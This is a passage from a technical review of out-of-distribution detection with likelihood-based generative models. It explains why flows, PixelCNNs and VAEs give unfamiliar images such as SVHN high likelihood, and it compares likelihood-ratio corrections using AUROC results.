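*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes another single-image measure of typicality, the steepness of the log-density around the image. An isolated spike in the density should be steep even if its peak is high. This measure has done well on some benchmarks. But Kamkari, Ross and colleagues got mixed results when they computed it with normalizing flows in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024). Its AUROC was 0.72 for SVHN images under a CIFAR-10 model and only 0.20 for CIFAR-10 images under an SVHN model.

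### The entropy of the data

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity for the average log-likelihood of data from any distribution Q under a model p:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p(x)] = -\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - \mathbb{H}[Q]$$

The KL divergence measures how badly the model describes Q. The entropy of Q measures how unpredictable the data are and doesn't depend on the model. High entropy lowers likelihood even under a good model. Simple images have lower entropy than varied photographs, so they can score higher even if the model describes them worse.

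In the Gaussian example, the model describes the ID data perfectly, so their KL divergence is zero, while that of the OOD data is 977 nats. But the entropy of the OOD data is 2,129 nats lower, so their average log-likelihood is 2,129 − 977 = 1,152 nats higher than that of the ID data.

Results from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the entropies of image distributions, which nobody can measure exactly. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 encodes SVHN test images at 2.389 bits per dimension (BPD), and one trained on SVHN encodes them at 2.057 BPD, so using the wrong model adds only 0.33 BPD. The CIFAR-10 model encodes CIFAR-10 test images at 3.464 BPD, which is 1.41 BPD more than SVHN images need under their own model. These values are only upper limits on the entropies, because no model is perfect, but the difference between the data sets is much larger than the increase from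 using the wrong model. MNIST shows the same pattern: using the Fashion-MNIST model adds 0.57 BPD, while the two data sets differ by 1.70 BPD.

OOD images can score higher on average without most of them outscoring most ID images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound the chance that a random OOD input outscores a random ID input using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean. If the gap between the two scores has mean μ and variance s², that chance is at least 1 − s²/μ². In the Gaussian example, μ is 1,152 and s² is 1,632, so the chance is at least 99.8%.

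On this account, the typicality test also has a gap, because it uses the entropy of the ID data but not that of the incoming data. An OOD set with a higher KL divergence and a correspondingly lower entropy can have a typical likelihood. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model cancels the incoming data's entropy on average, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer this as a reason why likelihood ratios work.

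The identity holds for every model, so it cannot explain why the KL divergence of SVHN is so small. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this problem. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN had no possible images in common, a perfect CIFAR-10 model would give SVHN images zero density, and the KL divergence of SVHN would be infinite. Trained models don't behave this way, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the cause.

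### What flows learn

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces the failure to how flows process pixels. Each coupling layer uses one part of the image to shift and scale the rest. Larger scale factors raise the volume term, but they also push latent values away from zero, which lowers the latent density. The layer can keep these values near zero by first subtracting an accurate prediction of the pixels it is about to scale. An image therefore has a high likelihood when its pixels are easy to predict from one another.

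Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph or drawing. Flows such as RealNVP often divide the image in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours on every side. A RealNVP trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. The scale factors were largest in patches of a single colour, where prediction is easiest.

Kirichenko and colleagues then hid half of the image at a time instead, so that neighbouring pixels could no longer help much. The first layer predicted the bottom half from the top half poorly, as expected, but the later layers reproduced their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in its changes to the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. This co-adaptation, as Kirichenko and colleagues call it, works on digits as well as clothes,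 so it raises the likelihood of both.

They tested the explanation by making these shortcuts harder to use. In flows of the same size, the checkerboard pattern gave MNIST a higher likelihood than Fashion-MNIST, while a pattern that forces information through three layers before the flow can reuse it gave Fashion-MNIST the higher average. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers had a similar effect, lowering the likelihoods of MNIST while leaving those of Fashion-MNIST about the same. The changes helped less with CelebA faces, which still scored slightly below SVHN with either change.

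Flows have enough capacity to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of one data set and lower that of another, it separated the two. Ordinary training does not include this second objective. They also trained flows on features from an ImageNet classifier instead of pixels. Flows trained on the features of CelebA or SVHN detected the other data sets almost perfectly, but one trained on CIFAR-10 features detected SVHN with an AUROC of only 73%.

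Their evidence comes from flows with coupling layers. PixelCNNs and VAEs fail too, and a PixelCNN also predicts pixels from their neighbours, but these experiments do not show that either model fails for the same reason as these flows.

### The choice of latent distribution

When separate clusters of data share a single latent Gaussian, the model's continuous mapping has to join them, which creates areas of high density where there are no data. Kamoi and Kobayashi showed this in two dimensions with a flow trained on two separate clusters. Points between the clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the training data's −3.25. With two latent Gaussians instead of one, the average for points between the clusters fell to −40.11.

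They also repeated the variance calculation for a mixture of Gaussians. In a mixture, the distance that matters is to the centre of the nearest component, not to the mean of the whole data set. If each component covers only similar images, an OOD image near a component's centre must resemble those images, so very different images can no longer score highly by being close to the overall mean.

But joined clusters cannot be the whole explanation, because MNIST still received a high likelihood when Glow was trained on a single class of clothing, which leaves much less to join. Its negative log-likelihood was 1,792 after training on trousers alone and 1,595 after training on sneakers alone, far below the 2,680 it reached when the two classes had separate Gaussians. The separate Gaussians seem to move the digits out of the high-density regions in some other way, but Kamoi and Kobayashi do not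 explain how. Their method also had only a limited effect on Glow when they used CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set.

### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failure to errors in the models. They argue that nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. The true density of such images would then be zero, and a perfect model would detect every one. Trained models fail because they assign these images positive density.

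The typical-set explanation instead requires SVHN images to be possible, though extremely rare, samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the two distributions overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly, and a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than the true one. For example, a model whose density is proportional to p(x)/q(x), the ID density divided by the OOD density, ranks inputs in the best possible order. They also built a case in which a partly trained model beat the true distribution at OOD detection.

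These consequences are strange but logically consistent. In the Gaussian example, the best score for separating the two sets rises with distance from the origin, while the true ID density falls. The argument therefore depends on whether real image sets overlap, which is a matter of judgement because nobody can observe their distributions directly.

Zhang and colleagues also call the choice of the typical set arbitrary, because other sets contain nearly all the probability too. For a high-dimensional Gaussian, the typical set is a shell that holds almost every sample. Adding the high-density centre to this shell barely changes the probability, so probability alone is no reason to call the centre OOD.

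A model that fits its training data poorly can also give high likelihood to unfamiliar images. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) fits one Gaussian to data with separate peaks. The best fit peaks between them, so the model assigns its highest density to a point where data almost never occur. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the failure to a related problem, using a single set of weights when many others would fit the training data. But averaging five separately trained Glow models did not narrow the likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so a small ensemble of the same network does not solve the problem.

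Ordinary training does little to correct such errors. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any bounded density, another density exists with the same values on every training image and arbitrarily high values on a chosen finite set of OOD images. To construct it, they draw tiny balls around the training images so that the balls together hold at most half of the probability. They leave the density inside these balls unchanged and move the rest of the probability to equally tiny balls around the OOD images, where the density can be enormous because the balls have almost no volume.

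The construction in the proof would give held-out ID images zero density, so an ordinary test would detect the error, but it would miss a much smaller one. For example, a model could sample from a good CIFAR-10 model almost always and from a good SVHN model once in a million samples. Its log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 would fall by only about a millionth of a nat. SVHN images would take only 20 bits more to encode than under the SVHN model alone, or 2.06 BPD, far below the 3.46 BPD of CIFAR-10 images. An SVHN share as small as 10^−307 would be enough to reproduce the 2.389 BPD that Glow actually gives SVHN. An error of that size would not be detectable from the likelihood of held-out images or from any feasible number of generated samples.

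### High density with little probability

Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can give OOD images a high density without ever generating them. Images fill only a small part of pixel space. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of independent directions in which it can vary while staying where the model concentrates its density. A circle drawn on a page has an intrinsic dimension of one because a point on it can only move along the curve. Simple images have fewer such directions, so the region around them has less volume and can contain almost no probability even when its density is high.

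Their example is a three-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians. The one representing the ID data is shaped like a flat sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The one representing the OOD data is shaped like a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and the model draws from it with a small probability δ. The density is higher at the centre of the thread than at the centre of the sheet when ε is below about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, it is ten times higher, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread.

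This also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. If the OOD images had more ways to vary than the training images, high density across their large volume would add up to a high probability. The model would then generate such images, which it does not do.

The detector built on this idea accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its estimated intrinsic dimension are high. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension by moving the latent vector slightly in each independent direction and counting the directions that change the image by more than a threshold τ. For a diffusion model, they count the directions along which the model pushes slightly noisy copies of the image back towards the data, and subtract this count from the total number of directions. They choose τ using only ID training images, by matching the estimates to those of a simpler method based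 on each image's nearest neighbours.

| ID set | OOD set | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

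The AUROC figures for the combined detector are somewhat inflated. The detector has two thresholds, and the calculation uses the best pair at every false positive rate, which an engineer could find only with OOD data. Since one option is to use likelihood alone, the combined figure can hardly be lower than the figure for likelihood. The AUROC also depends on τ. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, it was about 0.73 on SVHN for two fixed values of τ and 0.936 for the calibrated value. Still, a rise from 0.063 to 0.936 is too large to come from the choice of thresholds alone, and it supports the prediction that SVHN images have a low intrinsic dimension under the model.

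Kamkari and colleagues also found that models almost always give their own generated images lower likelihoods than both ID and OOD images. This happened even with models trained on MNIST, where likelihood detects OOD images well. For flows, they suggest that smooth areas and sharp edges in real images make some latent values cluster tightly around zero, while generated images start from latent values with the full Gaussian spread. They have no satisfactory explanation for diffusion models.

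The finding complicates the typical-set explanation, because if generated images are less likely than training images, the training images lie outside the model's typical set. That may be why Nalisnick and colleagues' test worked much better when they estimated the entropy from training images instead of generated ones.

### Which explanations fit together

Variance, typical sets and entropy largely describe the same effect. In the Gaussian example, shrinking the OOD data lowers their variance and entropy and moves them out of the typical set. Greying a real image lowers its variance and entropy and also reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the greying experiment cannot show which of these properties raises the likelihood.

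Local pixel correlations and intrinsic dimension explain different things, and Kamkari and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary. Flows give images of house numbers a high density because the pixels are easy to predict. Despite this density, flows don't generate such images because the region containing them holds almost no probability. Both explanations are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' view that the high density is an error.

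The most useful experiments change the model while keeping the data, and therefore their variance and entropy, fixed. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the likelihood ranking of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by altering the coupling layers, and the typicality test detected notMNIST easily with a VAE but not with a PixelCNN. The data alone therefore do not determine the outcome, but they may contribute, since the same changes to the coupling layers still left SVHN with slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

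Kamkari and colleagues argue that poor fit is not the explanation, because a model gives OOD images higher likelihood than its own generated images, which it fits perfectly by definition. So likelihood can fail even when the ID data match the model exactly. Poor fit may still be why a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers any noticeable density.

The remaining disagreement is about the true density of OOD images, which is unknown for real data. Wang and colleagues got around this by training a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treating it as the true distribution. They made OOD images by setting half of each latent code to zero, which gave these images a higher true density than ordinary samples. A PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 ordinary samples correctly assigned the OOD images higher likelihood. But the same VAE generated both kinds of image, so their distributions overlapped by construction. The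 experiment shows that a correct model can assign higher likelihood to OOD images, but it doesn't show that house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs overlap in the same way.

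## How does a likelihood ratio correct the raw likelihood?

The log of a likelihood ratio is the difference between the log-likelihoods that two models assign to an input:

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

Here p_in is the density under a model of the ID data, and p_0 is the density under a second model. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a high density, but if the second model gives them an even higher one, the ratio p_in/p_0 is low and the detector flags them as OOD. Methods differ mainly in what they use as the second model.

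### The best test when both densities are known

Suppose an engineer knew both the ID density p_in and the density p_out of the OOD inputs that a system will receive. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best detector flags every x for which p_in(x)/p_out(x) falls below a threshold. Among all tests that wrongly flag a given share of ID inputs, this one misses the fewest OOD inputs.

Flagging a small region of input space causes false alarms in proportion to p_in and catches OOD inputs in proportion to p_out. To catch the most OOD inputs at a fixed false alarm rate, a detector should first flag the regions where p_out is largest relative to p_in. This holds for every false alarm rate, so the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* points out.

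The Gaussian example from the previous section, with ID data from N(0, 1) and OOD data with a variance of 0.25, shows the effect. For each dimension,

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} = 1.5x^2 - 0.69$$

Since x² averages 1 for ID data and 0.25 for OOD data, the log ratio averages 0.81 for ID data and −0.32 for OOD data. In one dimension, the ratio exactly reverses the likelihood's ranking, so the AUROC rises from 0.30 to 0.70. Over 3,072 dimensions, the log ratio averages about 2,479 nats for ID data and −977 nats for OOD data, with standard deviations of 118 and 29, so it separates the two almost perfectly.

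The ratio also gives a probability. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}}$$

If one input in a thousand is OOD, an input that is a hundred times more likely under p_out than under p_in has only a 9% chance of being OOD.

In practice nobody knows p_out, so every ratio method substitutes a guess, which *Falsehoods* calls an OOD proxy. Even Bishop's rule of flagging low densities fits this description, with a constant as the proxy. Samples from a constant density over pixel space look like television static, so the rule suits static better than house numbers. (A constant is also constant only in one choice of coordinates, whereas a ratio of two densities is the same in all of them.)

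The lemma supports a ratio only when its proxy resembles the inputs that actually arrive. This condition matters because almost any score S(x) can be written as the log of some ratio, by defining the proxy as p_in(x)·e^(−S(x)), rescaled to sum to one. *Falsehoods* does this for the entropy of a classifier's softmax output, and adds that nobody seems to know what the resulting proxy distribution looks like.

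A detector can also estimate the ratio without modelling either density. To do this, it learns to tell ID inputs from proxy inputs, as energy fine-tuning does. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this method to each pixel's feature vector, using outlier exposure to supply the proxy data.

### Background statistics

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an input consists of a background x_B, which follows general statistics, and a semantic part x_S, which contains the patterns specific to the ID data. In a Fashion-MNIST image, the background is the black area around the garment. If the parts are independent, p(x) = p(x_B)p(x_S), and a large, predictable background can dominate the product.

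Since nobody can cleanly separate the two parts, the method tries to cancel the background instead:

1. Train a density model on the ID data.
2. Make corrupted copies of the data by replacing each value, with probability μ, by a random one. For images this means any of the 256 pixel values.
3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the copies, optionally with a penalty λ on large weights. This is the background model.
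4. Subtract the second log-likelihood from the first, and flag inputs with a low result.

The noise should destroy the shapes but leave the general statistics. If both models describe the background equally well, its terms cancel and

$$\text{LLR}(x) \approx \log p_{\text{in}}(x_S) - \log p_0(x_S)$$

The method also assumes that the first model is more sharply peaked on the semantic part than the second model is. None of these assumptions holds exactly. For example, the outline of a shirt determines where the background begins, so the two parts are not independent.

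The images show the predicted pattern. Under a PixelCNN++, the share of black pixels in an image correlated with its log-likelihood at 0.85. When Ren and colleagues mapped each pixel's contribution, the black areas contributed most to the likelihood, while the objects contributed most to the ratio. The log ratios of MNIST digits clustered around zero, while those of clothing images were mostly positive.

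They ran three tests, two on images and one on bacterial DNA. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | Bacterial genomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.755 |
| MSP | 0.734 | 0.910 | 0.634 |
| ODIN (adapted for DNA) | 0.752 | 0.938 | 0.697 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.525 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.695 |
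| WAIC, 5 models | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.628 |
| Classifier: ID data vs corrupted copies | 0.455 | 0.508 | 0.635 |

The likelihood ratio improves greatly on the raw likelihood for both image pairs. It also beats the softmax baseline by a large margin on MNIST, but by only two points on SVHN, where ODIN and the ensemble did slightly better. Both of those methods need class labels, unlike the ratio. WAIC's score of 0.146 on SVHN nearly matches what Morningstar and colleagues found, and is further evidence against the perfect score Choi and colleagues reported.

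The last row is hard to reconcile with the Neyman-Pearson explanation. A classifier that separates ID images from their corrupted copies should estimate the same kind of ratio as the two density models, yet it did no better than guessing on either image pair. The two ratios are not identical, because the team tuned the amount of corruption separately for each method. Neither the clothing images nor their corrupted copies include any digits, so the training data do not determine the ratio for digits. The method's success must then come from how the two PixelCNN++ models extrapolate to digits, which the lemma does not cover.

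### Tuning the background model

Ren and colleagues chose μ and λ using OOD data separate from the final test data. They used notMNIST for the Fashion-MNIST model and greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model. They recommend a μ between 0.1 and 0.2 for most experiments, but the best value for Fashion-MNIST was usually 0.3.

They also tried tuning without real OOD data, using ID images with 2% of the pixels randomized as a stand-in. This selected μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, which still gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST. But in the tuning run they report for notMNIST, the same setting had an AUROC of only 0.414. Six of the nine settings in that run were worse than guessing, and the best reached 0.798. Raw likelihood already ranks notMNIST below the clothing images, so a ratio tuned this way could improve detection on one OOD set and worsen it on another.

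Rescaling the pixel values to between −1 and 1 before training, and training for longer, lowered the AUROC on MNIST from 0.994 to 0.936.

### Bacterial genomes

The method came out of a problem in identifying bacteria from DNA fragments, for instance to diagnose an infection. A classifier will often receive fragments from bacteria that nobody has catalogued. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria.

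Their benchmark imitates this by splitting bacterial genera by date of discovery. The ID data come from ten genera known before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. Sixty genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 provide the out-of-distribution data for tuning, and another sixty discovered later provide it for testing. Each input is a DNA fragment of 250 bases, written in the letters A, C, G and T. The density model is an LSTM, a network that processes the fragment one letter at a time and predicts the next.

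In bacterial DNA, the confounding statistic is GC-content, the percentage of bases that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75%. GC-content strongly affected the log-likelihood, so a fragment from an unknown genus could score highly because of its GC-content alone. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of GC-content.

The benchmark remains hard even for the likelihood ratio because the new genera are scattered through the same family tree as the known ones. Ren and colleagues suggest this is why the Mahalanobis score fell to 0.525. Genera genetically further from the ID data were easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.57 between distance and AUROC.

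### File size as the second model

Training a background model may be unnecessary, because ordinary compression software already captures general image statistics. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found that images with larger compressed sizes tend to have lower likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.9 or stronger across a dozen image sets. When they simplified random noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose at each step.

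Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_{\text{in}}(x) - L(x)$$

A high score indicates that the image is out-of-distribution (OOD). A lossless compressor implies a probability model in which an image compressed to n bits has probability 2^(−n), so the score is a likelihood ratio.

*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) reports that a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 encodes CIFAR-10 test images at 3.12 BPD and SVHN images at 2.13. FLIF, a modern image format, needs 4.19 and 2.93. The model uses 1.07 fewer BPD than FLIF on CIFAR-10 but only 0.80 fewer on SVHN, so the likelihood ratio correctly scores CIFAR-10 higher. Serrà and colleagues suggest zero as one possible threshold, which flags an image if the compressor encodes it in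 fewer bits than the model. On these averages, a threshold of zero would accept SVHN, so the threshold has to be set from the scores of ID images.

With Glow and FLIF, the correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950, and against CelebA from 0.621 to 0.863. It helped less where the OOD images are about as complex as the ID images. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose only from 0.526 to 0.535 on CIFAR-100, and fell from 0.642 to 0.589 on Tiny ImageNet. The result can also depend heavily on the compressor. For a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

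These figures are somewhat too high because the team compared OOD images with the ID images used to train the model, not with held-out ones. In their own control with Glow, the score separated CIFAR-10 test images from CIFAR-10 training images with an AUROC of 0.618. Without this bias, the AUROC would be 0.5.

### A general image model

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) used a second Glow as the denominator and trained it on a million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. They reasoned that a convolutional model learns much the same low-level statistics from any set of photographs. Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images ranked images by likelihood in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.96. Only a small part of the likelihood is specific to the training set. The general model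 encodes CIFAR-10 test images at 3.41 bits per dimension and the specialized one at 3.36, so the ratio depends on a difference of about 150 bits out of more than 10,000.

The table gives AUROC on held-out images for a Glow trained on the ID set, first using its likelihood alone and then dividing that likelihood by each of three different denominators.

| ID set | OOD set | Likelihood | PNG | Glow on Tiny Images | PixelCNN++ on Tiny Images |
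|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mean of nine pairs | | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.857 | 0.532 |

Using the general Glow as the denominator improved on raw likelihood for every pair. But replacing it with a PixelCNN++ trained on the same images made the detector much worse on SVHN and LSUN, even though PixelCNN++ is the better density model. Schirrmeister and colleagues explain that PixelCNN++ beats Glow by a wide margin on CIFAR images and by less on SVHN, so subtracting its log-likelihood penalizes the ID images most. A PixelCNN++ denominator worked well when the numerator was also a PixelCNN++. The second model seems to need the same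 quirks as the first, and this seems to matter more than how well it approximates any real distribution of OOD images.

Even the matched Glows reached only 0.668 on CIFAR-100, although CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues got 0.896 on the same pair with MSP, which needs labels.

The same pictures can serve as outliers during training. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 Glow to give Tiny Images a lower likelihood than the general model does. The ratio then scored 0.986 on SVHN and 0.845 on CIFAR-100, but the retrained model's likelihood alone scored 0.955 and 0.849. Most of the benefit on CIFAR-100 therefore came from training on outliers.

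They also found a method that doesn't need a second model. Glow sets aside parts of its latent vector at three successive scales, and the last part carries most of the information about the object. Using only that part's contribution to the log-likelihood gave 0.929 on SVHN and 0.600 on CIFAR-100, slightly below the ratio's results.

In a test on brain MRI scans, one scan type was ID and three others were OOD. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.533, the ratio to the Tiny Images model 0.683, and the ratio to a model trained on all four scan types 0.783. The last result does not fairly measure detection of unfamiliar inputs, because the denominator model had trained on the OOD scan types. The same subtraction also works on a classifier's features, where it gives the relative Mahalanobis distance.

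### A model that sees only nearby pixels

Zhang and colleagues trained the second model, a PixelCNN, on the same ID images as the first, but it predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. This local model can learn textures and edges but not whole objects.

| Trained on | Test images | BPD, full model | BPD, local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
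| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

Using distant pixels as well as nearby ones lets a model encode a CIFAR-10 image in about 400 fewer bits than a local model needs, but saves no bits on an image of a house number. The likelihood ratio between the full model and the local model measures this saving. Zhang and colleagues treat the full model as a product of a local and a non-local model, p_f(x) ∝ p_l(x)·p_nl(x), so dividing by the local model leaves the non-local one.

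The ratio's AUROC was 1.000 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, 0.969 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.949 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. The full model's likelihood gave 0.074, 0.113 and 0.602 on the same pairs. The method needs no extra data or noise, and Zhang and colleagues criticize the noise in Ren's method as lacking a principled justification. It does need a well-chosen window, because as the window grows, the local model turns into the full one and the ratio approaches 1 for every image.

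They tested only four dataset pairs. They left out CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 on the grounds that the classes overlap, and did not swap any ID set with its OOD set, so the results exclude the pairs on which other ratios did worst.

### Refitting the model to one image

Ren's and Serrà's scores work much worse on variational autoencoders (VAEs). Xiao, Yan and Amit applied both to a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 in *Likelihood Regret* (2020). Ren's ratio had an AUROC of 0.265 on SVHN, and Serrà's PNG correction had an AUROC of 0.032 on random noise, which the raw likelihood detected perfectly.

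The VAE encodes noise at 5.98 BPD and CIFAR-10 at 4.12. PNG cannot compress noise, so it needs at least 8 BPD, against about 5.9 for CIFAR-10. Subtracting PNG's figures from the VAE's gives roughly −2.0 for noise and −1.8 for CIFAR-10, and the lower score makes noise look more familiar. This error does not occur with a Glow, because it encodes noise at 9.38 BPD. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the VAE's narrow code smooths away the pixel detail that Ren's ratio depends on to contrast its two models.

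Their alternative, likelihood regret, asks how much better the VAE could do if it adapted to the image in front of it:

1. Compute the image's likelihood bound with the trained encoder and decoder.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder for 100 steps to raise the bound for this one image.
3. Subtract the first bound from the second. A large gain suggests an OOD image.

Xiao and colleagues describe regret as a log ratio between a refitted model and the original, but both models assign an image the same exact likelihood, because the decoder alone determines it and refitting leaves the decoder unchanged. The variational bound equals the log of that likelihood minus the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution over codes to the correct one, so refitting raises the bound only by reducing this divergence. Regret is the size of that increase. It therefore measures how badly the original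 encoder handles an image, which is a sensible sign of unfamiliarity but has little to do with the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

On the CIFAR-10 VAE, likelihood regret reached an AUROC of 0.875 on SVHN, 0.994 on noise and 0.974 on constant images, but only 0.714 on CelebA and 0.691 on LSUN. Refitting the decoder as well as the encoder reduced the AUROC on SVHN to 0.195, because a refitted decoder can fit any single image. The method adds up to 0.3 seconds per image.

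### Losing what the likelihood got right

Most of these methods are meant to correct likelihood on the dataset pairs where it fails. When those pairs are swapped, likelihood is already close to perfect and a correction can make detection worse. In the table of Glow results above, the PNG correction lowered the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.983 to 0.744. The SVHN model correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a low likelihood because they are complex, but subtracting their complexity offsets that low likelihood. Likelihood regret also did worse on this pair, with an AUROC of 0.924 compared with 0.982 for the likelihood of the same VAE.

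*Resultant* (2024) turns this into a general criticism. It measures a score by the gap between its average on ID data and its average on OOD data. Applied to a ratio, the change from the raw log-likelihood's gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[\log p_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p_0(x)]$$

The ratio widens the gap between ID and OOD data only if the second model assigns higher likelihood to the OOD data. If the denominator is fixed, as with a compressor, swapping the two datasets makes the gap shrink by the same amount that it grew before the swap. With FLIF, this amount is 1.26 BPD for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A ratio with a fixed denominator therefore cannot guarantee an improvement on every pair of datasets.

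But a narrower gap need not worsen detection, because the subtraction also removes variation within each set. Schirrmeister and colleagues' general Glow model assigns 2.34 BPD to SVHN and 3.41 to CIFAR-10, so subtracting its score narrows the gap by 1.07 BPD when SVHN is the ID set. The AUROC still rose from 0.983 to 1.000. The criticism shows that the ratio is not guaranteed to improve detection, but it does not show which dataset pairs will get worse.

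*Resultant* compares the methods on VAEs, with these AUROCs:

| ID set | OOD set | Likelihood | Ren's ratio | PNG correction | Likelihood regret | *Resultant* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 | 0.298 | 0.757 | 0.855 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.732 | 0.349 | 0.883 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.235 | 0.961 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.678 | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.756 |
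| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.993 | 0.948 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.572 | 0.703 | 0.507 | 0.616 | 0.712 |

Each of the three older methods scores below likelihood on at least one pair, usually slightly. The worst case in the paper is a ratio between the layers of a hierarchical VAE, which scored 0.942 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.347 with the datasets swapped.

The paper's detector changes the VAE's likelihood by replacing the standard Gaussian over codes with a distribution fitted to the codes of the ID images, and by adding a complexity term that is largest for images about as complex as the average ID image. The term penalizes images that are either too complex or too simple, so the detector avoids the PNG correction's mistake on swapped pairs. However, the term can do little when both sets are equally complex, and the paper's main comparisons don't include CIFAR-10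 against CIFAR-100.

Results also vary widely between papers. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, the complexity correction scored 0.993 on the VAE in *Resultant* and 0.524 on the one that Xiao and colleagues trained, both with PNG. On Glow models, Xiao and colleagues got 0.518 and Schirrmeister and colleagues got 0.744. One result for a score like this is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another network, even with the same images.

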